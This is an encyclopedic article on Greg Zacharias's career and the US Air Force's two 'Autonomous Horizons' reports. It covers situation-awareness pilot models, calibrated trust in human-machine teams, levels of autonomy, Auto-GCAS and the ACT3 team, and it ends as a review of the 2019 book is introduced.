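# Greg Zacharias and the US Air Force's "Autonomous Horizons" reports

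## Greg Zacharias's career and who wrote the two reports

Greg Zacharias is an engineer who spent most of his career building software for the military, including computer models of how pilots judge a situation and decide what to do. From 2015 to 2018 he was Chief Scientist of the US Air Force. The Chief Scientist's office produced two volumes on autonomous systems, both titled *Autonomous Horizons*. Mica Endsley, Zacharias's predecessor, wrote the first, published in 2015. Zacharias wrote the second, published in 2019, with researchers from two Air Force institutions.

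An autonomous system is a machine or program to which a person can give a goal and limits without specifying how to reach the goal. The line between autonomy and ordinary automation is not sharp. In the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), Endsley described traditional automation as software that performs only the specific actions its designers gave it. She treated autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on how far a system can pursue a mission's goals without outside help, under uncertainty, for long periods, with little or no communication, and while making up for its own failures. An autopilot that holds a heading is automation, while an aircraft that loses its radio link, meets a storm on its planned route and works out another way to the same search area is much closer to autonomy.

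### Who wrote which volume

Mica Endsley wrote the first volume, though its timing makes it easy to credit to Zacharias. Endsley signed its opening letter as Chief Scientist on 1 June 2015, and the report went out that summer, after Zacharias had taken over the office in June. In *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems*, his written testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee that November, Zacharias (2015) told members that the volume was "authored by my predecessor, Dr. Mica Endsley". Its views on teams of people and machines are therefore Endsley's, except where Zacharias also adopted them himself.

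Endsley also planned the series. The 2015 report already announced plans for a second volume on machine intelligence that could cope with uncertain surroundings, and a third on cyber security, communications, command and control, and checking software. Zacharias adopted the plan and told Congress he would publish both volumes during his tenure, as detailed road maps for research. In 2016 he expected the second late that summer and the third in 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Building Skynet*.

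The second volume, *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), did not appear until March 2019, after he had left the post. Its title page lists only Zacharias, but the documentation form at the front adds three more authors: Steven Rogers and Mike Mendenhall of the Air Force Research Laboratory, and Bert Peterson of the Air Force Institute of Technology, the service's graduate school. In the acknowledgments Zacharias calls the work "very much a team effort", thanks those three for contributions throughout the text, and names 29 other people who joined the discussions or supplied written sections. The publisher's disclaimer attributes every opinion in the book to "the author", in the singular. Zacharias is therefore responsible for the whole book, but readers cannot tell from it who drafted a given passage.

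The book also covers topics that the plan had assigned to other volumes. It has a chapter on trust and situation awareness, the subject of Endsley's volume, and an appendix on testing, which Endsley had reserved for the third volume.

### From a shuttle autopilot to simulated pilots

Zacharias studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the 1970s, as an Air Force second lieutenant, he worked on the space shuttle program at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. That job inspired his master's thesis, "Digital Autopilot for the Space Shuttle Vehicle", according to *Zacharias Pays Back Air Force as Chief Scientist*, a profile on the satellite company Intelsat's blog. He also has an MIT doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics, according to Fox News' *Air Force names new chief scientist*. Air Force Times' *Air Force hires new chief scientist* (2015) reported that he worked as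 a senior scientist at the research firm BBN and sat on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board. He was also a member of the National Research Council's Committee on Human Factors (the study of how people work with machines).

He then co-founded Charles River Analytics, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and for more than thirty years led much of its work on military command and control software. He was its president when the Air Force chose him as chief scientist. In the Air Force's announcement, *AF assigns new chief scientist* (Haux, 2015), he said running a small business had taught him that organizations put up barriers that suit their own local objectives, and that people can get past them. Charles River Analytics announced that Karen Harper would succeed him as president on 1 June 2015. After the Air Force post, he was chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office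 from 2018 to 2021, according to *Greg Zacharias*, a short biography from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA).

In the 1990s, Zacharias and his colleagues worked on models that imitate a human pilot, a different and harder task than flying the aircraft, as an autopilot does. Such models are useful because combat simulations need opponents and wingmen who behave as people do, mistakes included, and cockpit designers want to know how a pilot will interpret a display.

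Such a model needs some account of what a pilot knows at a given moment, and the two Chief Scientists' work on this subject overlapped long before either held the office. In 1988 Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next, with each level depending on the one before. A driver sees brake lights far ahead, understands that traffic is stopping, and expects the truck behind to arrive too fast. "Situation Awareness," a chapter in the National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a study of how to represent human behavior in military simulations, used Endsley's three levels as its framework. The study's preface credits Zacharias with drafting material on situation awareness and on planning.

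One of these models was called SAMPLE, for "situation awareness model for pilot in-the-loop evaluation". Zacharias and four colleagues presented it in 1995, and the Air Force later ran a SAMPLE program to supply simulated pilots for an air combat simulation. The 1998 chapter describes how pilot models by Zacharias and colleagues worked but does not use the name SAMPLE.

The model first detects events. Cockpit instruments give continuous, slightly noisy readings, so the software estimates the true value with a Kalman filter, a standard method for extracting a signal from noise. It then turns the estimate into an event such as "altitude is low". Zacharias and colleagues used fuzzy logic for this step, which lets a statement be true to a degree, because a fixed threshold of, say, 500 feet would count an aircraft at 499 feet as low but not one at 501. The perceptual stage also allows the simulated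 pilot to make errors from misreading a dial. Without it, the pilot would know everything in the simulated world exactly.

Next the model judges the situation. It treats possible situations as hidden causes and events as their effects, links them in a network of probabilities, and reasons backward from effect to cause with Bayes' theorem:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E)

P(S) is the probability of situation S before event E, P(E | S) is the probability of E when S holds, and P(E) is the overall probability of E. The result, P(S | E), is the probability of S once E has occurred.

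For example, suppose an engine fault occurs on 2% of flights, and a warning light comes on in 90% of flights with a fault and 5% of flights without one. In 1,000 flights, the light will come on in 18 of the 20 with a fault and 49 of the 980 without one. Since 18 of those 67 warnings are real, the light raises the probability of a fault from 2% to about 27%, but a false alarm is still more likely.

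The model then predicts what other signs a fault would produce, and those predictions guide where the simulated pilot looks next. Suppose the pilot checks a second gauge that is as reliable as the light and errs independently of it. If the gauge also indicates trouble, the probability of a fault rises to about 87%.

The last step is to choose an action based on those beliefs, and the 1998 chapter describes two ways to do it. One is a rule that attaches a procedure to each situation. The other is to multiply the value of each outcome by the probability of the situation that produces it, add up the results for each action, and pick the action with the best total. To continue the illustration, suppose turning back has a loss of 10, flying on with a fault has a loss of 100, and flying on without one has no loss. Before the light comes on, flying on has an expected loss of 2, so the pilot continues.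 Afterward, it has an expected loss of 27, so the pilot turns back, even though the engine is probably fine.

Earlier models used "if this, then that" rules to infer situations directly from events, and had performed poorly. They could reason in only one direction, did not account for uncertainty and stored no record of what had just happened. The probability networks dealt with all three faults. Zacharias and colleagues used them to infer the phase of an air combat mission, the relative strength of the two sides and a suitable way to intercept, and applied the same approach to diagnosing trouble in nuclear power plants.

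Real pilots may not think this way. Bayes' theorem gives the right answer, but psychologists had found many cases in which people depart from it. A typical pilot might take the warning light as near proof of a fault, and the model would fail to predict that. The 1998 panel called this an open question and suggested that modelers might one day have to "detune" the mathematics to match human performance. The panel also wrote that "Little actual validation has been conducted", and nobody had yet shown that these carefully built models predicted what pilots do.

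### The 2008 study and the trouble with validation

Ten years later Zacharias returned to the problem, editing a National Research Council (2008) study with Jean MacMillan and Susan Van Hemel. The Council carries out studies for the US government on behalf of the National Academies. This one covered behavioral models of everything from a single decision maker to urban populations and whole nations. The study committee sorted the models into four kinds: macro models of whole organizations or societies, micro models of individuals, meso models of the groups and networks in between, and integrated models that link the levels. A simulated pilot is a micro model. The committee held that the best kind depends on the problem, so none is correct in general.

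The study distinguishes verification ("Did I build it right?") from validation ("Did I build the right thing?"). A physical model can be simple to validate. An engineer who has modeled a weapon's effect on a tank can fire the weapon at a tank. There is no such test for a model of how an insurgency forms. In *Pitfalls, Lessons Learned, and Future Needs*, the National Academies study's chapter on past mistakes, the committee wrote that the most one can do is run the model on historical data and see how well it accounts for events. Even a valid model of this kind gives a range of possible outcomes, not an exact forecast. The committee knew of no model of human or organizational behavior that a military sponsor had accredited, meaning formally approved for a particular use.

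Experiments on people do not fill the gap. The National Academies' *Common Challenges in IOS Modeling* (IOS means individual, organizational and societal) explains that people differ widely, that they learn from one trial to the next, and that small things the experimenter has not controlled affect their behavior.

The committee began with the model's purpose. Its first example was a farmer deciding whether to fertilize a corn field. If a government program pays for the fertilizer, and fertilizer raises the yield in both wet and dry years, the farmer should use it, so a model that cannot forecast rain is still good enough for the decision. In the second example, a military unit must choose how to enter a village that may have a hostile mayor and may hide a resistance cell. The committee drew up a table of entry methods and likely outcomes, then pointed out that the table had no column for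 a friendly mayor with a resistance cell in the village, so a commander who relied on it would get no warning of that case.

This approach led the committee to treat usefulness as the final test. The National Academies' *Behavioral Modeling and Simulation* recommends that military users with operational experience be the "ultimate judges" of whether a model's results are useful. That is sensible for a tool people consult every week, but it works less well for a rare crisis, where users may see one outcome or none and can't tell whether a model was right or merely lucky.

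In the same study, the committee warned about ambition, using the example of the Joint Simulation System, a Pentagon project meant to serve every military service and nearly every purpose. The project ran from 1995 to 2002 and cost $1.8 billion, after which the Defense Department fell back on smaller models. The committee admitted that many of the study's authors had fallen into one or more of the pitfalls it listed.

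### What the Chief Scientist could do

In June 2015 Zacharias became the 35th Chief Scientist of the Air Force. The Chief Scientist advises the Secretary of the Air Force, who is the service's civilian head, and the Chief of Staff, its senior general. The office "serves an advisory role", according to the 2015 report, and does not decide Air Force policy, so neither volume of *Autonomous Horizons* is binding. Zacharias kept to this role in his testimony. On a recommendation that weapons programs should separate software from hardware, he said only that the research side knew of the goal, and he declined to comment further because the matter belonged to the acquisition branch.

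Much of that testimony describes work others had begun. The Air Force Research Laboratory had commissioned its autonomy strategy in 2013, and late that year the Defense Department had set aside $15 million a year for three years for autonomy projects in its laboratories. Defense News' *Interview Air Force Chief Scientist Dr. Greg Zacharias* (2016) shows his own priorities more clearly. He named five technologies he thought would be transformative: hypersonic flight, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, remotely piloted aircraft, nanotechnology and autonomy. He also wanted the Air Force to buy faster, saying, "We can't afford decades of time for weapon system development."

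Zacharias distinguished autonomy "in motion", meaning robots and vehicles such as drones, from autonomy "at rest", meaning software that stays put and helps people think, for instance by searching the surveillance video that analysts were then watching by eye. He expected that the radar analysis done by crews in the back of the Air Force's JSTARS surveillance aircraft would eventually be done by machines or moved to the ground. An aircraft that needs less communication gives an enemy less to jam, but he also saw a risk in putting "all your eggs in the computer basket", since somebody then has to make sure that the computer behaves as it should.

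In 2016 Zacharias said that the Air Force had asked industry for ideas for a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed one, and that he expected a demonstration in 2020 or 2021. Asked whether people should worry about "Terminator"-style armed robots, he told reporters that such machines were far off but "always a concern". He thought most of the benefits of autonomy would come from "non-killer applications" such as decision aids.

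## Brittleness, situation awareness and trust in teams of people and machines

A decision aid helps only if the person using it can tell good advice from bad. In the 2015 report, Endsley argued that people often can't. Automation fails outside the situations its designers foresaw, so people have to supervise it. But people who only supervise lose track of what is happening and step in late, and advice from an imperfect aid can mislead them and slow them down. Endsley argued that designers should address this by planning the person and the machine together, as a team.

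### Brittle automation and late intervention

Endsley calls the first of these problems brittleness. Brittle automation works well in the situations its designers planned for but needs a person's help in all others. One flight-planning program from the early 1990s calculated routes around storms as if the weather forecast were certain. It found good routes when the forecast was stable, but when storms were volatile it could recommend flying between two that might merge.

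Endsley thought more capable software would not remove the need for people. Complex hardware has more ways to fail, complex software has more bugs, and an enemy creates situations the designers never considered. Systems that learn can cover more conditions than a programmer could list, but Endsley asked whether a system that stops learning after its training would become brittle again. In the 2019 book, Zacharias and colleagues gave the example of an image classifier, which can mislabel a picture when the right kind of noise is added, even though a person still recognizes the object.

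So people have to watch the automation, which they do badly. Endsley described an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which a person overseeing automation is slow to notice a fault and then to work out what it is. She gave three causes: displays often give little feedback on what the system is doing, attention can fade after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring, and people take in information more passively when they watch a task than when they perform it. Zacharias and colleagues recount how a DC-10 airliner touched down at Kennedy Airport about 50 knots too fast and halfway along the runway. A faulty automatic throttle was probably responsible. The crew never noticed, and apparently were not watching the airspeed.

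Endsley had studied the problem in the laboratory. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people run a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. While it worked, people benefited most from having the machine carry out the actions. After a failure, they found it harder to recover if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Person and machine also did worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone, which complicates the argument for human-machine teamwork.

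### How advice changes pilots' decisions

According to Endsley, people blend a machine's recommendation with their own judgment, so a wrong recommendation makes a mistake more likely. Even a right one gives them more to consider, which can slow the decision. She preferred aids that critique a plan the person has already made, by simulating it and pointing out flaws. As evidence, she cited an experiment with the storm-avoiding program described above, reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994).

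Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, took part, and ten used each of three versions. In one version, pilots sketched their own route and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. A second also let pilots ask for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. In the third, the computer also proposed a route automatically when it detected a problem. Every pilot worked through the same four flights.

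For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the experimenters picked weather that would lead the computer to suggest a poor route, between two severe storms. One of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, so they did not simply obey the computer. Several pilots rejected the better western route because of turbulence late in the flight, then fell back on the computer's route without examining it as closely. Layton and colleagues concluded that "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation.

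Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one, and by Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the designs made no difference.

Another of the four flights gives firmer evidence. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who had computer suggestions took the computer's route past a storm, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own. Most of the sketching pilots stayed farther from the storm, because drawing each leg made them look closely at the map and consider that the forecast might be wrong. Both routes were reasonable, so the result shows that a design can change how pilots think, but not that suggestions make them choose badly.

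Sketching also led to some inefficient routes. On one flight, four of the ten sketching pilots picked a route that took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. On the way to San Antonio, one pilot went around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the sensible route needed.

The experiment did not test a critic, either. The sketching version showed the consequences of a pilot's plan but did not critique it, and Layton and colleagues only proposed a warning function for later designs. Their results give some support to letting people plan first, but they do not establish Endsley's statement that critiquing aids "work much better".

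Endsley's premises also support alternatives to teamwork. If people supervise badly, designers could automate less, or automate a narrow job so completely that nobody has to watch it. Endsley partly accepted the first option, advising designers to automate only where necessary and at the lowest level that will do.

### Six levels of autonomy

Endsley divided any task into monitoring the situation, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. The more of this a machine does, the higher its level of autonomy. She described six common levels:

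| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Nothing | Everything |
| Implementation aiding | Carries out tasks, as a flight management system does | Makes every decision |
| Situation awareness support | Combines data into a picture that suits the decision | Interprets it and decides |
| Decision aiding | Lists and ranks options | Chooses |
| Supervisory control | Monitors, decides and acts | Sets goals and steps in when needed |
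| Full autonomy | Performs the whole function | Neither guides it nor intervenes |

Flexible autonomy means that control of a task can move between person and machine, and up and down the levels of autonomy, as circumstances change. Endsley expected people to hand over more control when they trust the system in the present situation, can check its work, face little risk from a mistake, need its speed or reach, and can predict what it will do. The person should usually decide when to hand over control. The machine should take over by itself only in emergencies, such as when a pilot has passed out or a missile leaves no time to react.

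Zacharias and colleagues describe a system of this kind that the Air Force Research Laboratory built for controlling several uncrewed vehicles. The operator calls a "play", such as watching a building from the air. If the operator specifies only the play and the place, the software chooses a vehicle and a route. The operator can also specify more of the details or steer one vehicle by hand.

Flexible autonomy has a weakness, which is that somebody has to keep track of it. Endsley warned designers against adding modes because pilots misread which mode they are in, yet five functions that can each run at any of six levels have 7,776 possible combinations. Her answer was shared situation awareness, in which person and machine keep each other informed of their goals, tasks and predictions of what will happen next. Otherwise a pilot may try to break off a landing while the automation continues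 it. But Endsley also said that automation tends to reduce the awareness that flexible autonomy depends on.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when a person relies on a system as much as its performance in the current situation warrants. Endsley called this "informed trust". Zacharias adopted the idea in his 2015 testimony to Congress, where he said that overtrust leads to misuse and mishaps, and undertrust leads to disuse and inefficiency.

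These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 90% of cases fall inside an aid's operating envelope, the range of conditions it was built for. The aid is right 95% of the time inside the envelope and 60% of the time outside it. A person working alone is right 80% of the time, both inside and outside the envelope.

- Always trusting the aid: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%
- Never trusting it: 80%
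- Trusting it only inside the envelope: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%

Calibrated trust gives the best result, but it is only two points better than blind trust, and a little misplaced doubt cancels the gain. If the person spots every case outside the envelope but also overrules the aid in a fifth of the cases inside it, the team's accuracy falls to 90.8%, which is worse than the aid alone. In this example, the person improves on the aid only if they wrongly overrule it in fewer than about 15% of the cases inside the envelope.

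People therefore need to know more than a system's general reliability. They need to know whether it can handle the present case, and a design can hide that from them. In 2016 a driver died when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to identify a truck across its path. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also faulted the Tesla's design for letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods.

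### The four tenets of trust

In chapter 3 of the 2019 book, Zacharias and colleagues name four "tenets of trust" that designers should address from the start. One is cognitive congruence and transparency. A congruent system approaches a problem much as a competent person would. For example, a traffic jam means being late for work to a commuter, but a machine with no information about the commute will miss this. A machine that reasons differently from people should at least let them follow its reasoning.

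Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubted that interpretability matters much, asking, "How important is the interpretability of your taxi driver?" People ride in taxis without knowing how the driver's brain works. Zacharias and colleagues joked in a footnote that it matters once the driver has taken you to the wrong airport. They argued that in many uses, people need to understand and correct a decision more than they need the best possible one.

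LeCun's comparison works when a system has a long record in conditions like those it will face. Fewer systems have such a record in war, where an enemy also tries to change the conditions. A passenger can also ask a taxi driver where they are going and tell the driver to turn around, and being able to do the same with a machine is much of what the book recommends.

The next tenet is situation awareness, which requires person and machine each to understand the surroundings, the mission, their own condition and the other's. Zacharias and colleagues cite experiments by Demir and colleagues, who found that in all-human teams, offering information before a teammate asks matters more than requesting it, and that teams with a machine member did less of both.

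Human-systems integration, which means fitting displays and controls to human abilities, can conflict with transparency because showing a machine's calculations may clutter the screen and require extra training. A system that avoids interrupting a busy person can improve performance regardless of how reliable the system is.

For the last tenet, teaming and training, the book draws on a review of 51 studies of human teams. Workshops, simulations and reviews after a mission improved performance, but classroom lessons in teamwork did not. Zacharias and colleagues thought that only simulation would suit teams with machines, because machines lacked the language skills for workshops or reviews. Machines now converse well enough that this limit no longer applies.

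The two volumes give partly conflicting advice on whether machines should communicate like people. Endsley told designers to avoid avatars, facial expressions and glib conversation, because people overestimate a machine that seems human and lose trust when it disappoints them. Zacharias and colleagues listed the lack of natural communication, including tone of voice, facial expressions and body language, as a barrier to trust. They also recognized that people can overestimate humanlike machines, citing ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging its users' sentences and fooled many of them.

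The two positions are compatible if designers separate ease of use from human appearance. An operator can circle an area on a map and say "loiter here" to a machine with no face. But natural methods are not always better. In one test the book cites, people seated at a monitor who made frequent inputs worked more efficiently with a mouse and keyboard than with speech or touch.

### Auto-GCAS

The Air Force's best-known success with trust is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. It is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious. These crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

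The system continuously checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and projects possible escape paths. At the last possible instant, it takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns it to the pilot with the wings level. Waiting that long keeps it from interfering with pilots who are flying low on purpose. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, and the first pilot it saved was making a steep strafing attack, as Air Force Magazine reported. Another was a trainee from an allied country who had passed out under high acceleration, according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

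When Zacharias testified in November 2015, Auto GCAS had been credited with saving two pilots. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, now credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents, according to its *Auto GCAS* page. One of the system's developers estimates in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions.

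Its use is spreading. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes how it recovered an F-22 that was reportedly upside down. Aviation Week reported that the US Navy plans to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

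Zacharias told Congress that research on trust had been one of the keys to the acceptance of Auto-GCAS. In a two-year study around the system's introduction, researchers worked with test pilots, operational pilots, engineers and managers to learn what influenced trust. A four-year study of pilots in the field followed. In the 2019 book, Zacharias and colleagues cited research on Auto-GCAS to support the view that people trust a system more when they accurately understand how it decides. This is evidence about how much people trust a system, but not about whether their trust is calibrated, which depends on how well the system performs.

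Zacharias presented Auto-GCAS as an example of human-machine teaming, but it involves little teamwork. The pilot does not have to monitor it, discuss a plan with it or take over when it fails. Endsley used it as her example of full autonomy, the level at which a person cannot intervene, although Defence Blog notes that pilots can override it.

An ordinary autopilot, by contrast, flies for long periods and relies on the pilot to notice trouble. A US safety group for general aviation, which covers most private flying, recently warned that overreliance on autopilots and fading hand-flying skills can contribute to the same kind of crash that Auto-GCAS prevents (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). Auto-GCAS is therefore better evidence for automating a narrow emergency task completely than for passing control back and forth.

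### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who studies how people use computers, objects to calling machines teammates. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argued that the word encourages designers to imitate people when they should exploit what computers do differently, and that it blurs responsibility, which only people can bear. He would rather designers build powerful tools that people control.

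A National Academies committee led by Endsley defended the idea of teams in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), arguing that people and AI systems can form a team without being equals and that people should stay in charge. This answers the worry about responsibility more fully than the worry about imitation. The dispute is partly about wording, since Shneiderman and Endsley both want people to control machines they can understand. But Zacharias and colleagues also discuss machines that negotiate goals and propose changes to who does what, which is much more than a tool does.

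Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

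*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), by Ethan Goh and colleagues, reports a trial with 50 doctors that fits this pattern. Doctors who could consult a chatbot scored 76% on diagnostic cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

These results count against any general claim that teams beat their best member. They bear less on Endsley's main concern, which was what happens when a machine operates in conditions its designers did not foresee. In the invented example above, only a tenth of cases fell outside the envelope, and the team with calibrated trust was two percentage points more accurate than the better partner alone. If half the cases fell outside, the aid alone would be right 77.5% of the time, the person 80%, and a team with perfectly calibrated trust 87.5%.

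## What the 2019 book asks of autonomous systems, and who decides on the use of force

In the 2019 book, Zacharias and colleagues described the kind of machine they wanted people to be able to trust, but they chose not to define autonomy formally. Engineers had tried to put autonomy at the top of a scale that began with manual control. The levels were hard to define in a way that helped designers, and people adapted to automation in unexpected ways. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop using levels.

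Zacharias and colleagues instead described working with an autonomous system as much like giving orders to a capable subordinate. A person tells the system what to do, what not to do and perhaps why, but not how. "What not to do" includes the rules of engagement, the military's instructions on when its forces may use force. "Why" is the commander's intent.

Suppose a rescue coordinator sends an uncrewed aircraft to find a lost hiking party, tells it not to cross a border, and explains that the hikers must be out before a storm arrives. The aircraft finds them cut off by a flooded river. Because it was given the reason for the search as well as the order to find them, it can start looking for a place where a helicopter could land instead of ending its job once it has found them.

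This description is too broad to be a definition. The owner of a Roomba robot vacuum gives it a job without telling it how to do it, yet Zacharias and colleagues classified the Roomba as merely automated. They therefore added three kinds of requirements: proficiency, trust and flexibility.

### Proficiency and flexibility

Proficiency means being good at the job. Zacharias and colleagues named four properties it depends on, each meant to address a common failing in existing systems.

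| Property | What the system does | Failing it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Situated agency | Senses its surroundings, assesses them, decides, acts and then checks the result | Weak links between sensing and acting |
| Adaptive cognition | Switches between ways of reasoning, from simple rules to planning | Reliance on one method that breaks down in unexpected conditions |
| Multiagent emergence | Works with other systems, so that the group can behave in ways its designers did not plan | Reliance on a single machine that does everything |
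| Experiential learning | Changes its own workings in light of how well it performs | Software that stays the same for life |

A basic thermostat has a little situated agency because it measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off. A newer one that also detects whether anyone is in the room has more. The book's example of learning across a group is Tesla's cars, which pass on what one car learns to all the others.

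Flexibility also comes in three kinds. Task flexibility is the ability to change jobs, as when a surveillance drone starts jamming enemy radar. Peer flexibility is the ability to change rank within a team. Auto-GCAS, for instance, outranks the pilot only while it is preventing a crash. Cognitive flexibility is the ability to change how a problem is solved. For example, IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could draw on hundreds of question-answering methods.

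Proficiency and trust are both supposed to make flexibility possible. A machine needs proficiency to do something new. For example, a drone can't usefully switch from surveillance to jamming unless it can tell that the situation has changed and has the skills for both jobs. People also have to trust the machine enough to let it switch. As their trust grows, they can allow it more tasks, higher rank and more freedom in its methods.

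The dependence also runs the other way, so the scheme is harder to achieve than it looks. A machine that can change its task, rank and methods is harder to predict, and Zacharias and colleagues listed predictability among the qualities that build trust. Multiagent emergence adds to the difficulty because it includes group behavior that nobody designed.

In an appendix, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) applies the three flexibilities to 11 real systems, including an autopilot, an air-to-air missile, Google's self-driving car and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It classes none as autonomous. It credits Auto-GCAS and the Google car with peer flexibility and Watson with cognitive flexibility, but it credits no system with task flexibility.

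The classification is inconsistent. The appendix says the Google car changes its task when it makes an emergency stop, but doesn't classify it as having task flexibility. The first chapter cites both AlphaGo and Watson as examples of cognitive flexibility, but the appendix classifies only Watson that way. If the book itself does not apply the three terms consistently, an engineer would struggle to use them as design requirements.

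### A common architecture

Zacharias and colleagues blamed slow progress partly on researchers not knowing about one another's work. They named six communities studying the same problem with different vocabularies: robotics, cybernetics, cognitive psychology, neuroscience, and the "hard" and "soft" branches of AI. They argued that a shared architecture would help these groups communicate and let engineers reuse what they had built for one machine in another.

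In the book's example, software first merges data from sensors and databases. It then assesses the situation, makes a plan and chooses an action. The machine's motors, transmitters or other equipment carry out the action, the sensors pick up the results, and the cycle begins again. A learning layer adjusts the stages as the system gains experience, and a human teammate can inspect each one.

The design keeps knowledge about a particular job separate from general-purpose reasoning software. For instance, aircraft with similar aerodynamics follow equations of the same form, so engineers can keep the structure of a flight controller and recalculate only its settings for each new model. The book cites a 1974 work by Zacharias for this example. In another example, a network of probabilities is used to assess a situation, a method Zacharias and his colleagues had used in their pilot models in the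 1990s.

Zacharias and colleagues acknowledged that the architecture has no explicit means of generating and ranking goals, interpreting events as a person would, representing intuitive as well as deliberate thought, or handling emotion. The first gap is the most serious for their purposes because task flexibility, the one kind of flexibility that none of the 11 systems had, depends on setting and reordering goals.

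### What the Air Force should do

The book's recommendations fall into six groups. The first repeats the behavior designers should aim for, and the second calls for one or more common architectures and the technologies to implement them.

The third group concerns challenge problems for researchers. Some are general, such as replanning when conditions change, and others are military, such as combining intelligence from air, space and computer networks. Zacharias and colleagues advised against spending research money on problems that other industries share, unless the Air Force's version is too different for the same solution to work. One of their general problems was artificial consciousness. They did not think human-level general AI was possible at the time, but argued that a machine able to simulate possible pasts, presents and futures could cope better with events it had never encountered.

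The fourth group covers development. The Air Force should test ideas in wargames, then in more detailed simulations, then as prototypes. It should also store its data where AI researchers can access it, and raise the number of AI specialists at AFRL from about 20 in 2018 to 200 by 2022.

The fifth recommendation was to set up an Autonomy Capabilities Team at AFRL, and the sixth was to build a "knowledge platform". The platform would connect the people and machines that gather information with those that interpret it and those that act on it, much as Uber connects passengers with drivers.

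### What became of the Autonomy Capabilities Team

Zacharias and colleagues wanted a core team of about 30 people who would build working products as well as do research. They adapted 14 rules, including tight limits on staff numbers and paperwork, from Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced aircraft group. The team would be separate from AFRL's technical directorates but have equal standing, and its chief would report directly to the laboratory's commander.

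AFRL created the team under the name ACT3. According to AFRL, the Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff endorsed the model in 2018, before the book came out. The laboratory also says that Zacharias asked Steven Rogers to co-write the book with him. Rogers later led ACT3, and Mike Mendenhall, another co-author, became its chief technology officer. Both discussed the book with other ACT3 scientists, according to DVIDS's *2023 Autonomous Horizons Part 2* (2023).

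The book had proposed a team separate from AFRL's directorates, but ACT3 was at first inside one of them, the Sensors Directorate, according to Aviation Week's *AFRL Opens New Office To Focus On AI-Piloted Aircraft Problems*. AFRL's *QuEST EVENT* (2025) describes an arrangement closer to the proposal. It calls ACT3 an "AI Special Operations organization", commissioned by the laboratory's commander and run like a start-up as an alternative to the directorates. AFRL's *Mission Organizations* also lists ACT3 separately from them.

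ACT3 is the clearest example of the book's influence on later Air Force work. According to AFRL, Terry Wilson, one of its directors, presented the Autonomous Air Combat Operations program at a summit on autonomy. The team also includes Kerianne Hobbs, AFRL's lead for safe autonomy. Aviation Week's *Agility Matters* (2024) describes how she was impressed by a test flight in which a modified fighter carrying Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew dogfighting maneuvers by itself about as well as an experienced F-16 pilot.

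It is harder to show that the book's ideas shaped how such aircraft work. Rogers has argued that autonomous systems should share what they have learned with one another, according to Defense Daily's *AFRL Scientist*. The book calls this idea "cultural" learning, but Rogers helped write the book, so the similarity reflects Rogers's own consistent thinking more than the book's influence on anyone else.

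### A practical review

James M. Landreth, a US Navy lieutenant commander, reviewed the book for its publisher, Air University Press. He praised the book's wide range of sources and its effort to give different disciplines a common vocabulary, but made three practical criticisms.

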